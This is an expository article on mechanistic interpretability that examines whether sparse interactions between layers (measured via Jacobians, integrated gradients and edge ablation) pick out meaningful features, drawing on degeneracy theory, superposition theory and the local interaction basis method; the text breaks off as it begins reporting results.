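# Sparse interactions between layers as a criterion for meaningful features

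## What it means for features to interact sparsely

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained neural network carries out by studying its weights and the values it computes. Much of this work is a search for features. A feature is a variable, usually a direction in the space of a layer's internal values, that researchers propose as a unit of the network's computation. A layer has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a criterion for choosing one set of features over another. The usual criterion is that only a few features should be active on any one input. Since 2024, several research groups have also required interaction sparsity, which means that each feature should depend on only a few features in the previous layer and affect only a few in the next.

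It is not yet clear how sparsely features interact in trained networks. Many methods that find sparse interactions also favor them by design, so a sparse result may come from the network or from the method.

### Networks, layers and features

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, then applies a nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layer's outputs are called its activations, and each position in the output list is a neuron. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations vary with the input.

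Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector of activations, the residual stream, for each token. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately, multiplying its stream by a weight matrix, applying a nonlinearity, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Both add their output to the stream instead of replacing it, so an early layer's output can pass unchanged to a much later layer. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use for tests, each token's stream has 768 numbers and runs through 12 blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer.

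A single neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. The standard explanation, summarised in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), is the superposition hypothesis, which says that the network represents more features than the layer has neurons, along directions that overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) point out a simpler alternative in *The Local Interaction Basis*. A layer might have no more features than dimensions, along directions that don't line up with the neurons. Finding the features would then mean choosing new axes, which is what the local interaction basis method does.

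If superposition is right, the features outnumber the neurons, and the common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide network with one hidden layer that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active units. An encoder turns the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ into a much longer vector $\mathbf{z}$, and a decoder turns $\mathbf{z}$ back into an approximation of $\mathbf{h}$. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a latent, which researchers treat as a candidate feature, and the full set of latents with their directions is the SAE's dictionary. In a TopK SAE the encoder keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero:

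$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weight matrices $W$ and the constant offsets $\mathbf{b}$ to bring $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ close to $\mathbf{h}$. Other SAEs reach a similar result with a penalty on the size of the latents. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives around 32,000 as a typical number of latents for a layer of about 1,000 neurons, and its experiments keep 32 latents active per token.

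In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate latents and neurons for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100, and the latents scored significantly higher. Latents picked at random averaged 52.8, while the 30 latents with the largest effect on a task about people's biographies averaged 81.5. Results like these have led researchers who look for circuits (sets of features and connections that together do some job) to study SAE latents instead of raw neurons, a shift noted in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026).

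A related tool is the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active network trained to imitate an MLP layer's whole map from input to output, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations at a single place.

### Few active features, many connections

Suppose one SAE is trained on an MLP layer's input and another on its output. Farnik and colleagues describe the interactions between their latents as sparse if each input latent affects only a few output latents and each output latent depends on only a few input latents.

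Ordinary SAE training does nothing to encourage sparse interactions. With $k = 32$, 32 latents can be active on each side of the layer while every active input latent affects every active output latent, which makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 connections on a single token. If each active output latent depended on just three active input latents, there would be only 96 connections, with the same activation sparsity.

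Separately trained SAEs can also connect densely because their dictionaries don't match. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this can happen. A feature that has a latent in one layer's dictionary may have none in the next, or it may split into several narrower latents or merge into a latent for something correlated with it. For example, one dictionary might have a single latent for plural nouns, while a dictionary further along the residual stream has separate latents for plural animals, plural tools and so on. The single latent then connects to all the narrower ones, even if the layers between only pass plurality along. Marks and colleagues' circuits contain a similar case, in which several plural-noun features in different layers all connect to one another. A dense graph between two SAEs is therefore weak evidence that the network itself computes densely.

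Requiring sparse interactions can also distinguish features that activation sparsity cannot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, points out that if two features always occur together in the data, a method that only has to reconstruct the activations cannot reliably separate them without a further assumption. Sparse interaction could be that assumption. Suppose two features are always active together in varying proportions, and one later feature depends only on the first while another depends only on the second. Any two directions in the plane they span will reconstruct the activations equally well, but only one pair gives each later feature a single input.

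Saying that a latent depends on "few" others can mean few on each token or few across all the text the model ever processes, and the difference matters for interpreting the evidence. For example, a latent for the start of a sentence might have three strong inputs on any given token, but a different three each time, drawn from thousands. It would be sparse by measures computed on one token at a time, but a graph that pools many tokens would show thousands of edges going into it.

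### The argument for the criterion

Farnik and colleagues argue for interaction sparsity by analogy with computer code. A person can reason about a Python function that takes five arguments and returns one value, but a function of 32,000 arguments is nearly impossible to reason about, even if every argument has a clear name. They conclude that interpretable variables are not enough, and that turning a language model into readable source code will in some sense require finding a sparse set of connections between the variables.

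*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with about 16,000 latents after each of 26 layers, or 425,984 in total. Roughly 100 latents per layer are active on each token. Between two neighbouring layers there are about 268 million possible pairs of latents. On a given token, both latents are active in about 10,000 of those pairs, which is still too many to read one by one. If only five inputs mattered to each active latent, there would be about 500 pairs to read.

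The comparison with code proves less than it seems to. A function that averages 32,000 numbers has 32,000 arguments, but it is easy to understand because one rule covers all of them. A function is hard to understand when it has many arguments that each affect the result differently. It also matters whether a function has few arguments in total or only uses a few on each call. If it can use any five of its 32,000 arguments on a given call, a person who has followed one call can't predict the next.

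More importantly, the argument conflates two claims that need different evidence. The first is that sparse interactions are useful to the analyst, and the second is that they reveal the units in which the network computes.

There is some direct evidence that sparse interactions make networks easier to understand. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) takes widely used networks and refits only the final layer, which turns features into a decision, so that it uses far fewer features. Accuracy fell only slightly, and people understood the resulting models better. But the original final layer was dense, and the researchers replaced it with a sparse one that does nearly the same job, drawing on the same set of features. A sparse account of a network can therefore be fairly accurate and helpful to readers even where the original network had no sparse structure.

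Showing that features are the network's own units takes more than finding sparse interactions. If a method can produce sparsity in any network, trained or not, that sparsity would not be evidence of what the network learned in training. The same is true of sparsity that follows mathematically from the choice of axes, which is easy to get by accident, as the worked example below shows.

### Measuring an interaction

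To apply the criterion, one needs a number for how strongly one feature affects another. The most direct choice is a derivative: change an earlier feature by a tiny amount and see how far the later feature moves. The Jacobian collects these derivatives for all pairs of features in a matrix,

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z_i^{\text{later}}}{\partial z_j^{\text{earlier}}}$$

with a fresh matrix for each input. When the features are SAE latents on either side of an MLP layer, the calculation goes through three steps. The first SAE's decoder turns its latents into a vector of activations, the MLP transforms that vector, and the second SAE's encoder turns the result into the later latents. The Jacobian describes the whole chain.

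With 32,000 latents on each side, the matrix has about a billion entries per token. For $k=32$, the TopK rule makes all but 1,024 of them zero, so activation sparsity alone makes the matrix at least 99.9999 per cent zeros, regardless of how the layer computes. Farnik and colleagues therefore measure the share of large entries among only the 1,024 pairs of active latents. Nothing forces the entries for these pairs to be exactly zero, so in practice "no connection" has to mean an entry close to zero.

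A derivative describes only the effect of a small change around the present value, so it can miss the effect of a larger one. Suppose a later feature equals an earlier one up to a value of 1 and stays at 1 above that. When the earlier feature is 4, the derivative is zero, but reducing the earlier feature to 0 would reduce the later one from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by averaging the derivative along a straight path from a baseline to the actual activation and multiplying by the distance moved. If $F$ is the map from one layer's features $\mathbf{f}$ to the next layer's, and the baseline is zero, the effect of feature $j$ on feature $i$ at input $x$ is

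$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\right|_{\mathbf{z}=\alpha \mathbf{f}(x)} d\alpha$$

In the example with the flat stretch, the derivative is 1 along the first quarter of the path and 0 afterwards, so the attribution is 4 × ¼ = 1, which is correct. In general, the attributions to a later feature always add up to the difference between its actual value and its value at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the path replaces the integral. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5 per cent, and that the choice of baseline remains an open question. Zero is a natural choice for latents, which are off most of the time, but it is less obviously right for other kinds of feature.

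Bushnaq and colleagues combine the attributions for single inputs into an interaction graph. Its nodes are the features in each layer, and its edges show how strongly one feature affects another. Each edge's strength is the root mean square of the attributions over the dataset. A plain average would let positive and negative effects cancel, so a feature that raises another on half the inputs and lowers it on the rest could seem to have no effect on it.

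An edge in such a graph is an estimate, and edge ablation tests it by removing one feature's effect on one later feature while leaving its other effects in place. Setting the earlier feature to zero would remove all of its effects at once, so Bushnaq and colleagues run the layer twice. On the first run, they set the earlier feature to zero and keep only the resulting value of the one later feature. On the second run, they leave the earlier feature alone and keep the values of all the other later features. They then combine the two sets of values and pass the result through the rest of the network. To cut many edges together, they run the layer once for every later feature that needs a different set of inputs. The network might never produce the combined activations by itself, and they acknowledge that this could distort the result.

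The simplest single measure of a matrix or graph's density is the number of entries above some threshold, such as 0.01. This count is easy to read, but it depends on scale. Dividing every entry by ten lowers the count without changing the pattern of connections. Another measure is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. It is convenient as a penalty during training, and Jacobian SAEs use it this way, but it also depends on scale. To distinguish a sparser matrix from one whose entries are just smaller, Farnik and colleagues compare norms of different orders. If all the entries shrink together, all the norms fall at about the same rate. If the matrix becomes sparser, the L1 and L2 norms should fall while the higher norms, which depend mostly on the few largest entries, stay roughly the same.

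Edge ablation measures how many edges a network needs to keep its performance. Bushnaq and colleagues sort the edges by strength, remove the weakest first, and search for the smallest number that keeps accuracy or loss within a set limit. This count will be too high if the ranking puts an important edge near the bottom. Fillingham and colleagues avoid choosing a limit by measuring the damage at a series of edge counts and taking the area under the curve. They report this area both as it is and divided by the total number of possible edges, because either version alone can mislead. Adding latents that never fire improves the relative figure without making the interactions sparser, while a small dictionary can score well on the absolute figure even if everything in it connects to everything.

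### A worked example

Consider a layer with two inputs, two outputs and no nonlinearity:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the features are the neurons, each input affects each output and there are four connections. Now describe both the input and the output with a different pair of axes, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The first measures what the two neurons have in common and the second how they differ. The layer multiplies $(1,1)$ by 3 and leaves $(1,-1)$ as it was. In the new axes its matrix is

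$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and there are two connections, of strength 3 and 1. The layer computes exactly what it did before.

Rotating the axes does not change the sum of the squared entries, which is 10 in both descriptions. It does change the sum of the absolute values, the L1 norm, which is 6 among the neurons and 4 in the rotated axes. Minimising the L1 norm over rotations would lead to the sparse description. But halving every entry of the original matrix lowers its L1 norm to 3, below the sparse version's 4, even though all four connections remain.

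Every linear layer has a description like this, so having one doesn't show that this layer "really" works with the common part and the difference. Any matrix has singular vectors, a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and using them as axes makes the matrix diagonal. This is true of random matrices as well as trained ones. A nonlinear layer's Jacobian at a single data point is also a matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that its singular vectors always give the sparsest interactions for that point. For a whole dataset, they use a similar construction as their best guess, but they don't prove that it gives the sparsest result. Sparse interactions between one pair of layers are therefore weak evidence that the features are meaningful when the axes on both sides can be chosen freely.

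Things change when a second layer follows. Let it be

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is already as sparse as it can be among the neurons. The features in the middle are now the outputs of $W$ and also the inputs of $V$, so one choice of axes has to serve both. With the rotated axes that suited $W$, the second layer sends the two middle features to $(1,2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-2)/\sqrt{2}$. Those two directions are not perpendicular. A rotation of the output axes keeps the angle between them, and a diagonal matrix would need them at right angles, so no rotation of the output makes this layer diagonal. One can keep the neurons in the middle instead, and then $V$ is fine but no rotation of the inputs makes $W$ diagonal. The best that rotations can do for the two layers together is five connections, against the four one would get by treating each layer separately.

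This result depends partly on allowing only rotations. If the output axes may lie at any angle, pointing them along $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ makes the second layer diagonal. The same method works for a linear network of any depth if each layer's axes are the directions to which the previous layer maps its own axes. This is consistent with *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024), which argues on other grounds that a purely linear layer passes variables along without computing anything new with them. There is no computation to find, so any sparse description is as good as another.

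Nonlinearities take much of this freedom away, because the same axes then have to work for different inputs. Put a ReLU after $W$. On the input $(1,1)$ both neurons are on, the Jacobian is $W$ itself, and the count is as before: four connections among the neurons and two in the rotated axes. On the input $(1,-1)$ the second neuron receives $-1$ and switches off. The Jacobian becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

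which has two connections among the neurons. In the rotated axes it has four, of strength 3/2, 1/2, 3/2 and 1/2. So each set of axes is sparse on one input and dense on the other.

Sparse interaction is a strong criterion when the same set of features must make both the map into it and the map out of it sparse on all inputs. This is harder to judge for SAE dictionaries than for rotations, because 32,000 latents in a space of 1,000 dimensions leave far more room to arrange the connections. A pair of Jacobian SAEs around a single MLP layer must keep the connections between them sparse across a large sample of text, but each dictionary is constrained by a map on only one side.

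## Theoretical reasons to expect sparse interactions, and reasons to doubt them

The case for interaction sparsity as a criterion would be stronger if there were an independent reason to expect it in trained networks. One theory holds that many of a network's parameters do not affect what it computes, so a description that leaves them out has fewer connections. Work on superposition gives reason to doubt that interactions are sparse, because a network with more features than dimensions can hardly avoid having many small, unwanted connections.

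### Degeneracy and the effective parameter count

A network is degenerate if its parameters can change without changing what it computes on the data. For example, two linear neurons in a chain multiply their input first by $a$ and then by $b$. Only the product $ab$ affects the output, so the chain effectively has one parameter instead of two, and doubling $a$ while halving $b$ makes no difference.

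This freedom comes from the architecture, so researchers can allow for it in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that trained networks should have more of this freedom, which they call degeneracy, than the architecture requires. They draw on Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which describes how a Bayesian learner spreads probability over all the parameter settings that fit the data. If the parameters can change in many directions without worsening the fit, the setting lies in a large region of equally good settings, and that region receives more probability in total. Learning therefore favors degenerate solutions, which, according to the theory, should also generalize better to new data.

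To count the parameters that matter, Bushnaq and colleagues look at how quickly this region shrinks as the standard of fit becomes stricter. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose outputs differ from the original network's by less than $\epsilon$, where the difference is the mean squared error over the training data. The effective parameter count is

$$N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon) = 2\,\frac{d\log V(\epsilon)}{d\log \epsilon}$$

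If the error grows with the square of a change to one parameter, the allowed range for that parameter is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With $k$ such parameters, the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{k/2}$, so the formula gives an effective count of $k$. Free parameters place no limit on the volume, so they add nothing to the count. The two-neuron chain has an effective count of 1.

The standard theory lets the cutoff $\epsilon$ shrink to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues keep it finite so that two networks that differ only by noise count as the same, but the count then depends on the cutoff. For a single parameter $w$ with error $c^2w^2 + w^4$ and a small $c$, the count is ½ at a coarse cutoff, where the $w^4$ term dominates, and 1 at a fine one. They leave the choice of cutoff as an open problem. They also note that the theory's predictions apply directly only at the best possible fit,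 which real training rarely reaches.

### From free parameters to missing connections

The paper describes three kinds of structure that create free parameters. First, the activations in a layer may be linearly dependent, so that a weighted sum of some always equals another. Second, the gradients that flow back to a layer may be linearly dependent in the same way. Third, several ReLU neurons may switch on and off together. The proof about sparse interactions uses dependent activations and synchronised neurons, but not dependent gradients.

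It begins with the activations. Suppose a layer has three inputs, and the third always equals the sum of the first two. A neuron in the next layer with weights $(1,2,3)$ receives

$$x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3(x_1+x_2) = 4x_1 + 5x_2$$

Changing the neuron's weights to $(4,5,0)$ leaves its value the same on all the data and removes its connection to the third input. The same can be done for every neuron in the next layer, so one dependence among the inputs removes one connection per output neuron. This matches the one free parameter each neuron has, because adding any multiple of $(1,1,-1)$ to its weights doesn't change its value on the data. In general, if the activations span only $r$ of a layer's $d$ dimensions, one can keep $r$ neurons, express the others in terms of them, and adjust the weights on the $r$ neurons to replace the weights on the others.

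In the earlier example with a ReLU after $W$, no fixed axes worked for all inputs because one neuron could switch off while the other stayed on. But if the two inputs in the data always have the same sign, the neurons are synchronised, meaning both are on or both are off. Together they behave like a linear layer with a single switch. Multiplying their outputs by the inverse of $W$ gives two new features, which equal the first and second inputs when the switch is on and zero when it is off. This reduces the four connections to two. The next layer's weights absorb the reverse transformation, so the network's output stays the same.

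If $s$ neurons fire together and none of their weights are redundant, this step removes $s^2 - s$ connections. This is again the number of free parameters, not counting the rescaling that every ReLU neuron allows. Bushnaq and colleagues repeat the two steps for each layer, from input to output. For each free parameter of these two kinds, the resulting graph has at least one pair of features in adjacent layers that do not interact.

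### How much the result guarantees

The guarantee is weak for a layer that does a lot of computation. Suppose 1,000 neurons feed another 1,000 through a million connections. If every neuron in the second layer fires in step with exactly one partner, the result guarantees only 1,000 missing connections, or 0.1 per cent. For each neuron to have only about 30 inputs, 97 per cent would have to be missing. Synchronisation alone would guarantee that many only if about 985 of the 1,000 neurons all fired in step, which would make the layer almost linear. Dependence alone would guarantee it only if the activations spanned about 30 dimensions.

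The construction also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of connections. It guarantees a minimum number of absent connections, but the original network may already have that many. In the example with three inputs, a neuron with weights $(0,0,3)$ reads from one input. Folding the third input into the others changes its weights to $(3,3,0)$, so it now reads from two. The second step can shift connections from one layer to the next. If the synchronised pair feeds the diagonal matrix $V$ from the earlier example, the pair has four connections in and two out before the change of features, and two in and four out afterward.

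Some of the missing connections also result from how we count them. Once the weights have forms like $(4,5,0)$, the third input connects to no output. If we drop it from the graph, each of the two remaining inputs still connects to every output. The reduction in connections comes from a redundant variable, much as latents that never fire improve a relative edge count.

The choice of connection to remove is also arbitrary. Weights of $(0,1,4)$ or $(-1,0,5)$ would work as well as $(4,5,0)$, so any of the three inputs can have the zero weight. Weight decay, a common training method that penalizes the sum of the squared weights, would favor the original $(1,2,3)$, whose squares sum to 14, against 41 for $(4,5,0)$ and 17 for $(0,1,4)$. In this case the analyst adds the sparse description afterwards, and ordinary training would lead away from it. The sparse description doesn't establish that the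 remaining features are meaningful.

Bushnaq and colleagues call their construction "not very suitable" for choosing features in practice, because it relies on exact linear dependence and is cumbersome to extend to approximate cases. They also don't expect exact synchronisation to be common in real models. Their derivation covers dense ReLU networks, and they say it generalises to transformers but don't work out how. GPT-2, for example, uses a smooth relative of ReLU, so its neurons have no exact off state to share. The practical basis they propose instead removes dependence among activations and gradients but doesn't account for synchronisation, so the proof covers only part of what that method does.

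It is a plausible conjecture that idle parameters hide a network's structure, and that a description without them would be both sparser and easier to interpret. But the argument only covers sets with no more features than the layer has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a larger set of features might connect their framework to superposition, and leave that for future work.

### Why overlapping features interfere

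In superposition, reading one feature picks up a little of the others. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) examine how this affects connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note that they describe as very preliminary. Their simplest model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each reconstructed feature should depend only on its original, so the intended graph has 100 connections. The actual effects of the original features on the reconstructed ones are given by a 100 × 100 matrix $U = W^{\top}W$, where $W$ maps the features into the 20 dimensions. Many of the 9,900 off-diagonal entries are nonzero, and Olah et al. call these interference weights.

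A short calculation shows that the network can't avoid them. Because everything passes through 20 dimensions, $U$ has rank 20 at most, and for any matrix of rank $r$

$$\sum_{i,j} U_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\big(\sum_i U_{ii}\big)^2}{r}$$

If all 100 intended weights equal 1, the squared entries must sum to at least $100^2/20 = 500$. The intended weights supply 100 of that, so the unwanted ones must supply at least 400. The unwanted weights could be few and large if, for example, five features shared each dimension, but the network would then completely confuse each feature with four others. To keep each error small, the network has to spread the interference over many connections. If no unwanted weight exceeds 0.25, at least 6,400 of the 9,900 must be nonzero.

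Activation sparsity keeps interference between features tolerable. Suppose 32,000 features lie in random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. If 32 are active on a token, the interference in reading any one feature is typically about 0.18, compared with a signal of 1. But in the graph over all features, active or not, each feature has roughly 24,000 connections if the threshold is 0.01 and about 50 if it is 0.1. The same network would therefore pass or fail a test of interaction sparsity depending on the threshold chosen.

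### Computation in superposition

Recovering features unchanged involves almost no computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022), from researchers at Anthropic, showed that small networks could compute on overlapping features in a few limited cases. A more general theory began with work by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, whom *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) credits with introducing the problem of computing many logical ANDs in one layer.

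*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute the AND of every pair of features when each feature is either on or off and only a few are on at once. Using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. The paper's construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so that the neuron fires when at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging over all the neurons connected to both features $a$ and $b$ indicates whether both are on. The number of neurons required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

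This saving also creates stray connections. Say 20 neurons connect to both $a$ and $b$, and one of those also connects to a third feature, $c$. If $a$ and $c$ are on but $b$ is off, that neuron has a value of 1 and the other 19 are at 0. The average is 0.05 when it should be 0. So $c$ weakly affects the calculation of whether $a$ and $b$ are both on, even though it is irrelevant. If the input features are in superposition, their overlaps add more interference.

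Over several layers these errors could grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer, which passes the same features on with less interference. This lets a network with $d$ neurons per layer emulate a logic circuit with about $d^{1.5}$ features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares this with a construction by Adler and Shavit that comes close to $d^2$ by applying a threshold after each stage to clean up the values.

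Bushnaq and Mendel, who both worked on the degeneracy paper, extended the idea from logic gates to whole networks in *Circuits in Superposition* (2024). They compressed many small networks into one large one and found that the number that fits depends on the small networks' total parameter count, not their neuron count. In August 2025 they added a note saying that some of the mathematics was wrong, but that the errors did not much change the main conclusions. A commenter worked through the sum that enters a single hidden neuron and found that most of its terms are noise.

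The underlying computation may still be sparse. Hänni and colleagues build their circuits from gates with at most two inputs, so the intended interactions are extremely sparse. The extra connections appear when the circuit has to fit into too few neurons. Adler and Shavit prove that, for a broad class of problems, computing $m'$ features in superposition takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons and $m'\log m'$ parameters. These bounds limit how few weights the network can use, but not how sparse the intended connections between features can be.

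The two bodies of theory therefore differ more in what they predict an analyst with the right features would measure than in how they describe a network's computation. If networks compute in superposition, each feature should have a few strong connections that perform the computation, along with a great many weak ones that play no part in it.

### Whether trained networks compute this way

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. They are also asymptotic, so they are guaranteed to work only in sufficiently large networks. Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to each feature with probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, for $m$ features and $d$ neurons. With 32,000 features and natural logarithms, this is a valid probability only if the layer has more than about 11,600 neurons. A better choice of constants might work in smaller layers, but the proof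 does not show that it would work in a layer of 1,000. Hänni and colleagues also treat features as strictly on or off, and acknowledge that real networks may use continuous or dense ones.

One of its theorems makes the picture more plausible for real networks. A sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents every pairwise AND well enough for a linear readout to recover it, so training wouldn't need to find an intricate arrangement of weights. But the theorem also implies that a feature can be readable from a layer without the network ever using it, and Hänni and colleagues warn that this may be true of some SAE latents. This is also a good argument for looking at interactions, because a feature's effect on later features can show whether the network uses it.

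There is little direct evidence that trained networks compute in superposition. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel on GPT-2 small as weak evidence of error correction. It found plateaus around the model's activations where small changes hardly affect the output, which error correction would produce. A trained toy model also seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions in superposition with 50 neurons, because it did better than a network that handled only 50 of them should. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traces this advantage to an accident in the set-up, which mixed the inputs together in the answers the model had to learn. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. This undermines one example but leaves open whether larger networks compute in superposition.

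### What an experiment could check

Both theories predict that one could delete most connections between features with little loss of performance. According to the degeneracy account, the right description of the network omits many connections. If the network computes in superposition, the weak connections exist but don't help. A successful edge ablation is therefore compatible with either theory.

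The degeneracy argument leads to a more specific prediction that, among networks with the same architecture trained on the same task, those with lower effective parameter counts should have sparser interaction graphs. Researchers could train many such networks, estimate each one's effective parameter count, and check whether it correlates with the sparsity of the interaction graph. The proof guarantees only a minimum number of missing connections, so a weak correlation wouldn't contradict it, but it would remove much of the reason to expect degeneracy to produce sparse interactions in practice.

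Superposition predicts a continuous spread of weak connections, which should shrink if the layer becomes wider while the task and the features stay the same, and should vary between training runs. Olah and colleagues trained two copies of their simple model from different random starts. The intended weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. Longer training gave the interference more structure, but it still differed between the copies.

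Another test is to remove each connection separately and measure the loss. Removing an intended connection should increase the loss, while removing an interference weight should leave it unchanged or reduce it. This takes a lot of compute because the number of tests grows with the square of the number of features, and weight size is a poor substitute for the test. In a harder toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found that intended and interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them cleanly. Even if the two can be separated, there may be many intended connections. In a one-layer language model, Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* counts more helpful connections than the original model has parameters.

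These tests assume that the analyst found the right features without selecting them for sparse interactions. A method that rewards sparse connections can reduce interference by moving its features away from the directions the network uses, and the graph would then look cleaner because the features were wrong.

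## Rotating a network's activations: the local interaction basis

In May 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the criterion under the simplest assumption, that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The features are then a new set of axes for each layer, so there is no dictionary to learn, and the problem is to find axes that minimize interactions between neighboring layers. They call these axes the local interaction basis (LIB). In a post about the work, they explain that they left out superposition because they wanted to start with the simplest version of their theory and to try an approach whose success didn't depend on everyone else's.

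### How the method chooses its axes

The method needs a network in which each layer depends only on the layer before it. A plain MLP already has this form, but a transformer doesn't, because its residual stream carries values past the attention and MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat the stream as an extra input to every layer, which the layer passes on unchanged alongside its own output. They also turn the constant offsets into ordinary weights by adding a feature that always equals 1. Neither step changes what the network computes.

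For each layer, the method's first step uses only the activations. It subtracts their mean and finds their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It drops directions with almost no variance and divides the component along each remaining direction by its standard deviation. This is called whitening, and the resulting vector $\tilde{\mathbf{f}}$ has uncorrelated components, each with variance 1. Whitened activations stay white when rotated, so the method can then apply any rotation without undoing this step.

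It chooses the rotation by looking at the next layer. For each data point $x$, let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to $\tilde{\mathbf{f}}$. Stacking these matrices for all $n$ data points gives one very tall matrix, and its right singular vectors (the perpendicular input directions from the earlier worked example) become the new axes. They are also the eigenvectors of

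$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x J(x)^{\top}J(x) = V^{\top}\Lambda V$$

The eigenvalue of an axis is the average squared effect of a small step along it, summed over all the features in the next layer. An eigenvalue near zero means that the activations vary in that direction but the next layer ignores it, so the method drops it. It multiplies each remaining coordinate by its singular value, the square root of the eigenvalue, so that features with a larger effect get larger values:

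$$\hat{\mathbf{f}} = \Lambda^{1/2}\,V\,\tilde{\mathbf{f}}$$

The procedure needs the next layer's features before it can take their derivatives, so it starts at the output and works back towards the input. At the output, it uses the principal components without rescaling them.

In a transformer, a feature at one token can affect every feature at every later token, so the full Jacobian takes a lot of compute to calculate. Bushnaq and colleagues instead take the derivative of a random combination of the output tokens, each with a sign of +1 or −1, and average over many texts. One combination per text was enough. An earlier variant, the global interaction basis, takes derivatives of the network's final layer instead of the next one. On one network the two variants needed almost the same number of edges (131 and 82 in two layers, against 133 and 82), so they kept the local version, which takes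 less compute.

The axes do not depend on the starting coordinates. In their theoretical paper, Bushnaq and colleagues show that any invertible linear change to a layer's activations, with the matching change to the weights, gives the same basis, except that signs may flip and tied eigenvalues leave some axes undetermined. This removes some of the freedom that, according to the degeneracy account, hides a network's structure.

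### What remains unproven

If every layer is linear, the method provably makes every connection one-to-one. Every linear network can be described this way, so the result checks the method but is not evidence about trained networks. With nonlinear layers, the method is guaranteed to find the sparsest interactions only for a single data point. For a whole dataset, Bushnaq and colleagues chose the axes by a guess based on an extension of singular vectors to arrays with more than two indices.

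The earlier layer $W$ with a ReLU shows how the guess can go wrong. Give it four equally common inputs, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. These already have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlation, so the first step has nothing to do. Averaging over the four Jacobians gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The principal components of the outputs lie along the same two directions, so the method picks the rotated axes on both sides. Counting the nonzero derivatives on each input in turn, these axes have 2, 4, 4 and 0 connections, or 10 altogether. The original neurons have 4, 2, 2 and 0, which makes 8.

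The failure follows from the formula for $M$, which sums squared derivatives over the next layer's features. Rotating those features leaves the sum unchanged, so the method measures how much each direction affects the next layer, but not whether the effect falls on one feature or spreads over all of them. Because the method never minimises the number of connections, a very sparse graph would be fairly surprising and harder to attribute to the method itself. But failing to find one proves little, since a better set of axes might exist.

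### Results on small networks

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their basis with plain principal components, which ignore the next layer. Both bases went through the same edge-ablation test.

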